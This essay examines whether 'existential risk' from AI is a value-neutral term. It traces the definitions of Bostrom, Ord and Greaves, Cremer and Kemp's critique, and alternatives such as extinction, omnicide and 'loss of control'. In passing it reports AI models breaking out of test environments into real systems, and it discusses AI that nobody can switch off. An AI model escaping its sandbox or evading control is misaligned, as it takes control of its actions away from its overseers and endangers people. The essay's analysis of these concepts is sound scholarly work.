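# Is "existential risk" from AI a neutral term? The values in the concept, its intellectual origins, and what they show about the risk

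## What do "existential risk" and "value-neutral" mean here?

"Existential risk" means the danger that humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and it is now commonly used for the worst outcomes that artificial intelligence might bring about. Critics object that the term carries the moral and political outlook of the people who developed it. They had been making this objection for years before a resignation brought it to a much larger audience in September and October 2026.

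On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher there and at its rival OpenAI, wrote on the social platform X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported replies from two colleagues who agreed. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend or, on other accounts, goals that are good for people. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Coxon's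 posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The public was already primed for such a warning, because both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

The public argument began with the probability of catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described readers discovering that AI researchers routinely put it at 10%, 20% or more. Several critics thought this was the wrong place to begin. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball held that the real counter-argument concerned "the framing", not the probabilities, and complained that few journalists had asked where the claims came from. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, traced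 the industry's expectations of superintelligence to a belief system she called a cult. A month later Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, questioned whether the warnings were really a public service and saw reactionary aims behind them.

### Two senses of the term

In everyday use, an existential risk from AI is a risk that everyone dies. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, an essay of 2023, labels this the "colloquial" sense and supposes that most people have it in mind, since the adjective suggests existence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task.)

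The standard definition among researchers who study existential risk is broader: a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential for a good future. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts these catastrophes by what would be left afterwards: a world without humans, one where civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or one where civilisation is intact but permanently stuck in a terrible form.

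Suppose that a government used advanced AI to take control of the whole world and make its rule impossible to overthrow, and that most people born afterwards led miserable lives. The population might hold steady or even grow, so this would not be existential in the everyday sense, but it is a central case of the standard sense. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves lists such a regime among the reasons to think that a definition in terms of extinction is too narrow. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Greaves has some sympathy with readers who find "existential" an odd word for cases that are not obviously about the existence of anything, but she keeps it mainly for continuity with earlier discussions.

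A disaster's scale alone does not make it existential in either sense. The Truthdig essay cites an estimate that about 3 billion people would survive an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Such a war would kill most of humanity, but if the survivors rebuilt, it would count only as a global catastrophe. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity recovers. Below, "existential risk" has its standard sense, and "extinction risk" means a risk that all human beings die or that the species ends.

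The parties to the 2026 dispute did not always use "existential risk" in the same sense. None of the three Anthropic researchers used the phrase in the passages that Axios quoted. Coxon and Hubinger wrote about killing everyone, while Marks's parenthesis went beyond extinction, towards the standard sense. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, one of the most persistent critics, responded using the technical term. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, says that Bostrom coined it for any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans, so that failing to build the technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. A reader who had seen only Coxon's posts could reasonably wonder how utopia was relevant to them. The next section examines whether Bostrom's wording supports Torres's reading.

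### The movements behind the vocabulary

Critics and defenders often refer to several overlapping movements, including transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the species. Many transhumanists look forward to posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities far beyond our own. O'Connell (2026), who had spent months among people worried about AI a decade earlier, recalls Bostrom's long association with transhumanism in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*.

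Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Toby Ord, whose three kinds of catastrophe appear above, helped to build it. His work on global poverty led to Giving What We Can, whose members had pledged over 1.5 billion dollars to charities by the time Andy Fitch interviewed him for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. Many effective altruists hold longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the view that it is the overriding priority.

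The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong, whose members set out to reason well and worried about AI from early on. Coxon came from its London circles, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile summarised in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* finds rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists everywhere among those building AI and equally among those warning about it.

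The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres group all four movements with three others under the acronym TESCREAL, discussed below. The movements overlap, but holding one of these views does not commit anyone to the rest. For example, an effective altruist can donate only to malaria prevention and have no opinion about posthumans.

### Four ways a framing can fail to be neutral

In this dispute, a framing is the whole way someone presents a danger: the words they use, the question they ask, the proof they require and the people they consult. A framing is value-neutral if people who disagree about what is good could all adopt it without conceding anything to one another.

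Philosophers of science have long debated the role of values in science. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes cognitive values, such as accuracy and simplicity, from contextual values, which are moral, personal, political or cultural. Most philosophers consider cognitive values harmless because they think these values point towards truth. The "value-free ideal" asks scientists to minimise the influence of contextual values when they gather evidence and when they accept or reject a hypothesis. It does not apply to how scientists choose their subjects or how others use the results. A complaint that talk of existential risk is "not neutral" may therefore mean several things, some of which would also apply to respectable science.

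Values can enter through the content of a definition. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "dangerous technology", a phrase that judges a technology and also implies that its effects are hard to predict. The word "risk" is partly evaluative too, since in one common sense, given in the encyclopedia's entry on risk, it means the probability of an *unwanted* event. That evaluation is minimal, and few people would object to calling their own deaths unwanted. "Potential for a good future" involves a stronger value judgment, because applying it requires a view of which futures are good. Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, and finds that among existing definitions of existential catastrophe, only those in terms of premature extinction qualify.

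Values also enter when researchers choose which dangers to study, however neutrally they define them. Almost everyone accepts that the interests of scientists, funders and the public shape this choice. The philosopher Philip Kitcher explains that there are far too many truths, most of them dull, and only our purposes pick out the ones worth pursuing. Existential risk studies has such purposes. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, describes the field's aims as identifying existential and catastrophic risks, mapping their causes, understanding their ethical implications and finding ways to prevent them. The linguist Emily Bender objects to what such a focus neglects. In remarks reported by Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender accuses AI companies of directing public attention towards threats to humanity and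 away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Bender also thinks the companies' claims of power are unsubstantiated, but the complaint about attention could stand even if those claims were true.

Values also enter, less obviously, into how much evidence people demand. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no evidence ever makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects one has to judge how bad it would be to be wrong. A drug regulator, for example, has to weigh the deaths from side effects if it wrongly approves a drug against the deaths from disease if it wrongly bans it. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, and it appears in the responses to AI warnings. Axios conceded that the insiders' vague statements were "impossible to validate or appraise", yet thought it reckless to dismiss people who had seen unreleased models. The Truthdig essay, faced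 with similar warnings three years earlier, invoked Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still demand different amounts of evidence, because one is more afraid of ignoring a real danger and the other of believing in a false one.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a well-known solution in 1956. Instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, scientists could report only how probable the evidence makes them and leave the decision to others. Hubinger's "above 10%" is a probability of this kind. Heather Douglas replied in 2000 that values influence scientists' work well before the final verdict. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts disagreed about which tissue samples were cancerous, and the choice between a cautious and a lenient classification depended partly on how they weighed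 the danger to the public. Estimating the chance of human extinction involves many more judgements than classifying a tissue sample, and no experiment can repeat the event.

Finally, a framing can give some people power at the expense of others, even if nobody intends it. Bender, whom Ball quotes, laments that reporters treat people inside the industry as the experts, whether they promise wonders or disasters, and confine critics to a "sceptics box". Ball also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that regulation built around "a future fantasy" would neglect where power really lies. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues more sharply that warnings from inside the companies lead the public to stop asking whether to build such systems and ask only how. Establishing a charge like this requires evidence about who gained money, authority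 or legal protection, which a close reading of definitions cannot supply.

A framing can be neutral by one of these tests and not by another. For example, the claim "AI could kill every human being within ten years" contains hardly any contested values, but people may still argue about why anyone is raising it, how much proof is enough, and who benefits from the alarm.

### Three conclusions a critic may draw

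Critics of the framing reject different things. Some think the claim that AI will destroy humanity is false. UnHerd (2026) leaned this way two days after the resignation, arguing that humanity had already survived famines, plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. Defector called the extinction claims laughable when applied to the chatbots now on sale. To show that the claim is false, a critic has to give reasons about AI, its likely abilities or human resilience.

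It takes less to show that a claim is poorly supported. The Truthdig essay concludes that the claim about extinction is. Its author had once found the arguments somewhat convincing, but came to think that nobody had plausibly explained how an AI could actually kill every person on Earth, and that appeals to the unimaginable powers of a superintelligence made sensible discussion impossible. The essay judged the arguments of 2023, and better ones could overturn its conclusion. A poorly supported claim may also turn out to be true.

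Other critics think the claim is true, or at least serious, but badly framed. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends discussing extinction separately from stagnation, because people with many different moral views have reasons to prevent extinction, while stagnation mainly worries longtermists. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group outside the effective altruism movement, holds a similar view. Its *Position Paper* takes long-term risks from AI seriously but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence gets when existing models already need governing.

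In practice, critics combine these conclusions. The Truthdig essay tells readers not to care about existential risk in the standard sense, because its author finds the hoped-for future repellent, and then separately argues that predictions of extinction are poorly supported. Defector combines a claim of falsehood with a complaint about power. The first Talking Points Memo article is more careful. Its author considers the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism absurd, and is uneasy that so many of those who predict doom belong to these circles, but denies that the absurdity of these ideas would show that AI is safe.

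These distinctions organise the sections that follow. The contents of the definitions come first, because a critic who finds contested values there must still show whether those values affect the claim that AI could kill everyone, or only the term people use to discuss it.

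## What values do the standard definitions contain?

Bostrom (2002) derived the first definition in *Existential Risks* by sorting dangers according to how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner gets over, while a fatal crash is "terminal" for the driver. Ozone thinning affects the whole world, but humanity can cope with it. Dangers that are both global and terminal are existential risks, and their outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

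Most of the words in Bostrom's definition are descriptive. People with very different morals could agree on whether intelligent life from Earth still exists. Whether a change is permanent is also a question of fact, though nobody can settle it in advance. "Drastically" needs a threshold, which Bostrom does not give. The value judgment is mainly in "potential". Taken literally, humanity's potential includes everything it could become, even a species that spends a million years torturing animals, and few people would think it a disaster to lose that option. "Potential" therefore has to mean potential for something good, so readers need a view of what is good before they can apply the second half of the definition.

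Bostrom's paper contains two such views that conflict. In explaining "terminal", he wrote that the victims either die or lose most of their chance to live "the sort of life they aspire to". By that standard, a society that wanted to farm quietly for ever would lose nothing by doing so. But his classification of existential risks would count that society's future as a "crunch", in which human life continues but never gives rise to a posthuman society. The other categories are "bangs", which are sudden extinctions; "shrieks", in which posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable; and "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value.

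Bostrom acknowledged some of these assumptions. He noted that the definition of a bang presupposes that being alive is not worse than not existing. He also conceded that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what "desirable" means, although he thought some would qualify on most reasonable interpretations. In one of his examples, the answer depends on whether a desirable posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people alive today. If it must, a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of those people would have died first. The 150,000 deaths a day that he cited would already be part of the disaster. Bostrom did not try to settle whether "desirable" should have this meaning.

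Torres claims that Bostrom coined "existential risk" to mean anything that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans. This is partly right. Bostrom did write that a failure to develop technological civilisation would be an existential disaster, and he listed this "technological arrest" among the risks he called "crunches". But his posthumans need not be digital, and the risks he called "bangs" are ways in which everyone might die, such as an engineered virus or a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. He considered crunches much less likely than bangs and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

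*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a different complaint, that Bostrom set the threshold for existential risk unnecessarily high and so consigned planetary-scale violence to a lesser category. He did class a decade-long Nazi-style empire as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover, and he described the world wars as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He also insisted that an endurable catastrophe is not therefore acceptable. His classification ranks disasters only by whether humanity recovers, but the remark about ripples goes further because it presents the very long run as the perspective from which to judge them.

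### Technological maturity

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the definition to cover "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The new word "desirable" made the value judgment explicit. The word "premature" was necessary because, as Greaves points out, the laws of thermodynamics guarantee that humanity will die out eventually, and nobody regards that as a catastrophe to prevent.

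The revised classification replaces posthumanity with technological maturity, Bostrom's term for having the capabilities that give close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity may go extinct before reaching maturity. It may stagnate permanently, because civilisation collapses and never recovers, collapses repeatedly, or levels off far below maturity. It may also reach maturity in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it but come to ruin before realising its potential.

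"Technological maturity" is a descriptive term, and even someone who hated modern technology could in principle measure how close a civilisation had come to it. The value judgement comes from making it the standard, so that a civilisation that permanently falls short has suffered a catastrophe whatever its members think of their lives. Bostrom did not think maturity was enough for a good future, since in two of his four classes of existential risk a civilisation reaches it and things still go wrong. But he treated it as necessary for avoiding catastrophe, and someone who values a simple life, or human nature as it is, has no reason to agree.

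### Potential and expected value

Ord's definition in *The Precipice* is much shorter. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He does not mention technology, and he does not mention extinction separately because it would destroy that potential anyway. Almost all of the value judgment is in the word "potential", and Ord chose not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines that potential.

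In passages that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, Ord writes that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, anything that locked in the present state would be an existential catastrophe, such as irrevocably giving up further technological progress. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child, who does not suffer at once but may be far worse off in the long run. The comparison is persuasive because almost everyone agrees that education is good for children. There is no such agreement that ever more technology is good for a civilisation, so the technology example depends on Ord's condition that our potential greatly exceeds the present state.

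Greaves considers several ways of making "potential" precise and concludes that the workable version is equivalent to expected value. Defining potential as the value of the best future still possible would leave out events the concept should plainly cover. If a global dictatorship took power and had a 1% chance of being overthrown, the best future would still be possible, so potential in this sense would not have fallen. Defining it as how well things would be likely to go if humanity followed the best possible policy would exclude many of the cases that worry people, which are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act so well.

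Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed a definition in those terms: an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". To calculate expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability and adds up the results. The dictatorship then counts as a catastrophe when it takes over, because good futures become much less likely. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe. In simplified form, Greaves's version of the test is:

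E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

The left-hand side is the expected value lost through the event. The bracketed term on the right is what humanity would lose if it died out immediately and painlessly, and α is the fraction of that loss needed to count as large. Greaves suggests that 90% would be suitable, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

The probabilities in this formula are descriptive, at least in principle, but the values are judgments about what matters. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say only that "value" refers to whatever we care about and want in the world. A monk and a transhumanist could both use the formula, but they would classify different events as catastrophes. It would not work at all for some people who think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. Greaves notes that on this view early extinction may not be bad, in which case it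 cannot serve as the benchmark for other disasters.

### Counting future lives

The best-known attempt to quantify humanity's potential is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which asks what we lose by delaying space settlement. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ (10 trillion) stars. He used estimates that a very advanced civilisation could power 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ per second. Dividing these figures gives 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ in the whole supercluster. If each mind lives for roughly a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom's more conservative version assumes 10 billion biological people per star, which gives 10²³ lives per century.

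Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, while an existential catastrophe wastes nearly all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he reckoned that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He addressed the argument chiefly to utilitarians, and it works most straightforwardly for total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live.

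Estimates of the total number of future lives differ enormously. *Democratising Risk* cites a low figure of 10¹⁶ from Jason Matheney, who assumed that humanity stays on Earth, and a high one of 10⁵⁸ happy simulations from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The low figure is how many people would live over a billion years if the population stayed at a billion and each person lived a hundred years.

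Suppose that humanity permanently gives up advanced technology but lives well. If each generation has eight billion people who live 80 years, a billion years contains 12.5 million generations, or 10¹⁷ lives. Measured against a potential of 10⁵⁸ lives, that is one part in 10⁴¹, so giving up technology was an existential catastrophe and almost as complete a loss as immediate extinction. But if the potential was only 10¹⁶ lives, the same people living the same lives for the same billion years reached ten times that potential, and nothing was lost.

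Doubt about whether humanity will ever settle the stars makes little difference when adding up expected lives. If the future with 10⁵⁸ lives has only one chance in a trillion trillion, and the simple world's 10¹⁷ lives follow otherwise, the expected number of lives is still about 10³⁴, and abandoning technology still loses almost all of them. The loss would fall to half only if the chance were about one in 10⁴¹. Nobody has grounds for such an exact and extreme estimate, so in practice the decision to count those lives at all determines the result.

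That decision is only partly moral. Someone might exclude simulated lives without disagreeing about what is good, because they think the engineering is impossible or that a simulation would have no experiences. Others may object on moral grounds, holding that people who never exist lose nothing by not existing, or that what matters is how well people live and not how many there are. On the second view, the simple world is no worse if its inhabitants are as happy as the simulated minds would have been.

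### Cremer and Kemp's case

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were working in the field they criticise when they released the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Democratising Risk* argues that the field grew up within a "techno-utopian approach" based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. This approach holds that a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, especially in posthuman lives, and that failing to realise this value would be an existential catastrophe, which we have an overwhelming duty to prevent. The 2024 revision keeps this account of the definitions almost unchanged.

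The charge of transhumanism is well founded for Bostrom. Three of his four classes of existential risk in 2002 refer to posthumans, and in 2013, as *Democratising Risk* points out, he wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. The evidence of total utilitarianism is more indirect. None of the definitions requires adding up well-being, though *Astronomical Waste* does add it up, and without some such sum it is hard to see why a billion good years on Earth should count as a near-total loss. Bostrom maintained in 2013 that many theories of value make it enormously important to reduce existential risk.

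Strong longtermism is a claim about what we should do first, so a definition of a type of event cannot contain it. Someone can accept Bostrom's whole definition and still give priority to people who are hungry now. Bostrom argues for prioritising existential risk elsewhere in his 2002 paper, where he says that reducing it should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. He offers the resulting maxim, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster, as a rule of thumb that other moral aims could limit. Cremer and Kemp are right that these ideas appear together in the best-known texts, but a reader can separate them. Cremer and Kemp allow for this when they call the approach they describe an "ideal type" whose elements not every author accepts.

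Some of their descriptions are harsher than the definitions themselves. They write that Bostrom's typology counts anything short of fully exploiting the available matter as failure. Yet both of his definitions require a *drastic* loss, and in 2002 he excluded a civilisation that runs out of resources after realising a good part of its potential. They also say that the definition treats nuclear extinction and a billion sustainable years without major technological progress as morally equivalent. But two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, just as two crimes need not be. The objection is much stronger against the expected-value definition combined with the 10⁵⁸ estimate, because the two outcomes then differ by only one part in 10⁴¹.

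Cremer and Kemp accept that the definitions based on potential and expected value are, in theory, more neutral than Bostrom's. But they object that abstract wording can hide values, sometimes even from the researcher, without removing them. Bostrom at least states his transhumanist commitments, so others can reject them or correct for them. They observe that *The Precipice* leaves potential undefined but devotes much of its final chapter to an admiring vision of expansion into space. It also treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, without explaining why a good future would need farming, cities or writing.

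Ord could answer the last point without appealing to progress. People without science cannot deflect an asteroid, so they may die out sooner. But Bostrom thought it uncertain whether a primitive human society would be more vulnerable to extinction than other animal species. This reply also makes collapse bad mainly because it leads to extinction.

The complaint about hidden values is most convincing when someone uses an abstract definition to produce a number. The expected-value formula favours nobody's values if "value" is left undefined, but then it also yields no probabilities. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and to reach any such figure he has to decide, at least roughly, which futures count as ruined. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists have repeatedly reported his estimate as the chance of extinction, although the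 two are meant to be very different.

They also argue that the definitions are too vague for a risk assessment that other researchers could repeat, since nobody has specified how large the loss must be or how likely it must be to last. Greaves accepts a vague threshold because the concept itself is vague. That works for a philosophical discussion, but analysts who want to compare estimates would need to agree on a threshold first.

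### Safety first, values later

Ord leaves "potential" undefined because he does not think humanity is ready to define it. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his three-stage strategy. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It should then undertake a "Long Reflection" on which futures are best, and only afterwards try to achieve its potential.

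*Long reflection*, an entry on the same forum, gives Ord's estimate of the reflection's length as centuries or more, while the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years. In a passage quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill argues that people have made moral errors in the past and that later generations may regard some of our own beliefs as a travesty, so we should keep our options open until we know better. Keeping options open is close to the opposite of imposing a techno-utopian blueprint, and it deserves more credit than the critics give it.

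Existential security is a demanding condition. Ord calculates that at a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk began at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90%.

Cremer and Kemp reply that this puts the stages in the wrong order. They argue that we must decide what our potential is, which is the task of the Long Reflection, before we can identify threats to it or know when the risk has become low. They partly accept the likely objection that some outcomes would be terrible on almost any view. Most people would want to avoid extinction, and an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good options at once. They expect much more disagreement beyond such cases, which is one reason they propose studying extinction separately from the ethics of the future.

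Ord's strategy survives the objection, but it can be called neutral only for some outcomes. Extinction removes every human future, so anyone who thinks the future is worth having can oppose it before the reflection begins, without a complete theory of the good life. Permanent stagnation, by contrast, closes off posthuman futures but preserves ways of life that rapid technological change might destroy. Calling it a catastrophe means ranking those options, which Ord wanted to postpone.

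The disagreement also affects how humanity reaches safety. Cremer and Kemp observe that a transhumanist may regard slower technological progress as a risk, while others see risk in faster progress. But a pause that later generations could end would not be an existential catastrophe under either standard definition, because Bostrom requires a *permanent* loss and Ord's example is an *irrevocable* renunciation. *Astronomical Waste* implies that even a very long pause would be worthwhile if it made the eventual transition safer.

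Under the standard definitions, a disaster in which AI killed everyone alive might not be existential, depending on what the machines were like and what they did next. Few of the people alarmed by Coxon's resignation would have considered this. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and an AI that killed every human would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. Still, in 2002 he listed a superintelligence that annihilates humankind among the bangs. Greaves writes that the replacement of humans by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the AI is sentient as well as intelligent, or if it goes on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for a similarly broad category, but he counts it as a catastrophe if we unknowingly replace ourselves with something much less valuable, such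 as machines incapable of feeling.

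## Can the danger be defined without those values?

"Extinction" is the obvious candidate for a neutral replacement, because we can tell whether people still exist without a theory of humanity's potential. Some public warnings, laws and academic papers already use this term or a similar one. Others describe the danger as a loss of control over AI, without specifying an outcome.

### Extinction and killing

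The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence warning signed by prominent scientists and the heads of AI companies. The warning begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places this risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention potential, technological maturity or people not yet born, and someone could sign it purely for the sake of their own children. Its value judgement is explicit in the words "should be a global priority", but it doesn't specify who would go extinct.

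The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code (2022), defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It classes lesser disasters as global catastrophic risks if they are serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A collapse without recovery is existential for Bostrom and Ord, but under the Act it is only a global catastrophic risk. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) kept this division in the assessment they wrote under the Act for RAND, a research organisation.

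The Act's wording keeps some of the older assumptions. "Set back" implies that civilisation is moving towards something, and someone who regards industrial society as a mistake could dispute which events set it back. Congress also defined a third, much looser term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which includes anything that may destroy critical infrastructure. A hazard can therefore fall under a term containing the word "existential" in American law even if it could not cause extinction.

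Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, deal with killing rather than extinction. They call an event omnicidal if it kills all or almost all humans, and they sort such events by who intended the killing: no one, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. They wrote the taxonomy for people who ask how AI could end humanity.

In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario, robots become popular companions, acquire legal rights and come to dominate the workforce, the markets and the electorate. Solar panels for machines are more profitable than crops, so the farmland disappears and most of the remaining humans starve, although nobody set out to kill them. The robots may be thriving. On the impartial view that Greaves describes, it might matter a great deal whether they can feel anything, but Critch and Tsimerman count the event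 as omnicide either way.

They leave out extinction through falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent, and they apologise in case the omission is a moral failing. They also leave out remedies, because most of these require balancing security against liberty and deciding who should hold the power to prevent disaster. Even their sorting of omnicides into types is partly moral. Following the legal doctrine of transferred intent, they class it as *intentional* omnicide when a government sets out to kill its enemies and ends up killing nearly everyone. But whether an event is omnicide at all depends on how many people die, though "almost all" is somewhat vague.

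### Loss of control

Lawmakers and AI companies increasingly write about "loss of control". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the term means that at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control", and that people either cannot rein it in again or could do so only at enormous cost. Some experts think the consequences could plausibly be as bad as extinction, but the definition doesn't mention harm or contain a view of the future. It retains the factual question of whether anyone can still stop the machines.

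A dictator who rules for ever with the help of obedient AI still controls it, so the word "anyone's" excludes a central case of existential catastrophe in the standard sense from the definition. The definition does cover a world run kindly and competently by AI systems that nobody could ever switch off, because control would be gone for good. People who value self-government for its own sake would regard that as a disaster, while people who value it only as protection against ill-treatment might not. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the report's definition, notes that an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe but is likely to bring "less than ideal futures", and what counts as "ideal" again depends on a view of the good life.

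There is also no consensus on how much "loss of control" covers, according to a comparison of existing definitions by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if people could later regain it. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, could apply to a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer. The international report sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their authority becomes nominal, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on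 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it.

Stix and colleagues responded by distinguishing three degrees of loss of control. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, one for severity and one for how hard the harm would be to stop. "Deviation" causes some damage but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. Only "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, includes extinction. These three degrees are much clearer than a single label, but the severity scale uses economic impact as a stand-in for harm. It can therefore rank a disaster in a rich country above a deadlier one in a poor country, which is itself a contestable judgement.

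The table applies four of the definitions to the same imaginary futures.

| Future | Existential risk (2022 Act) | Omnicide | Loss of control (2026 report) | Existential catastrophe (standard sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that nobody can stop kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless valuable AI successors count as humanity |
| A war with obedient AI weapons kills 99% of people, and the survivors rebuild | No | Yes | No | No |
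| A government with obedient AI rules over miserable subjects for ever | No | No | No | Yes |
| People content with AI companions freely stop having children and die out | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI that nobody can switch off governs people kindly for ever | No | No | Yes | Depends on what humanity's potential is |

Only the first row gets a "yes" from all four, and it is the one that Coxon and Hubinger were warning about.

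### Cremer and Kemp's separation

Cremer and Kemp want to divide up the field's work as well as change its wording, and *Democratising Risk* proposes four separate areas of study. If the worry is a pandemic designed with the help of AI, researchers on catastrophic risk would estimate how likely such a worldwide disaster is and what contributes to it. Researchers on extinction risk would estimate how much it adds to the chance that nobody survives. The other two areas are mainly philosophical. Extinction ethics is about how bad the end of humanity would be and why. Existential ethics concerns which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the distant future, and so what would count as losing our potential.

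The proposal keeps every question that the standard definitions raise but lets people answer each one separately. A Buddhist, a transhumanist and a Catholic could check the same estimate of extinction risk without first agreeing on what the future is for. They could not do this with a single figure for existential risk, such as Ord's one in six.

Permanent tyranny fits the scheme less well. Existential ethics can establish that a certain kind of regime would be terrible, but someone still has to estimate how likely AI is to make such a regime possible and unbreakable. That is a question of fact, and the regime might arrive without extinction or anything that looks like a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp suggest that philosophers first specify dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Forecasters could then treat those as a fifth subject, alongside extinction.

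Cremer and Kemp claim that precise definitions and openly stated assumptions would make risk analysis more objective than it is now. But they accept that it will always be partly subjective and value-laden, and that judging whether a preventive measure is proportionate requires some ethical debate.

### The judgement in "risk"

Some of the values that remain are in the word "risk" itself. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson finds the idea of an unwanted event in four of the word's five common technical senses. The fifth concerns the conditions under which people make a decision. The philosopher Niklas Möller went further in a doctoral thesis, *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009). On the traditional account, a thick concept is a factual description with an evaluation attached, which one could in principle remove. Möller argues that the description and the evaluation have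 to be understood as a whole. If this is right about risk, no definition that uses the word can be purely descriptive, including the one in the Act.

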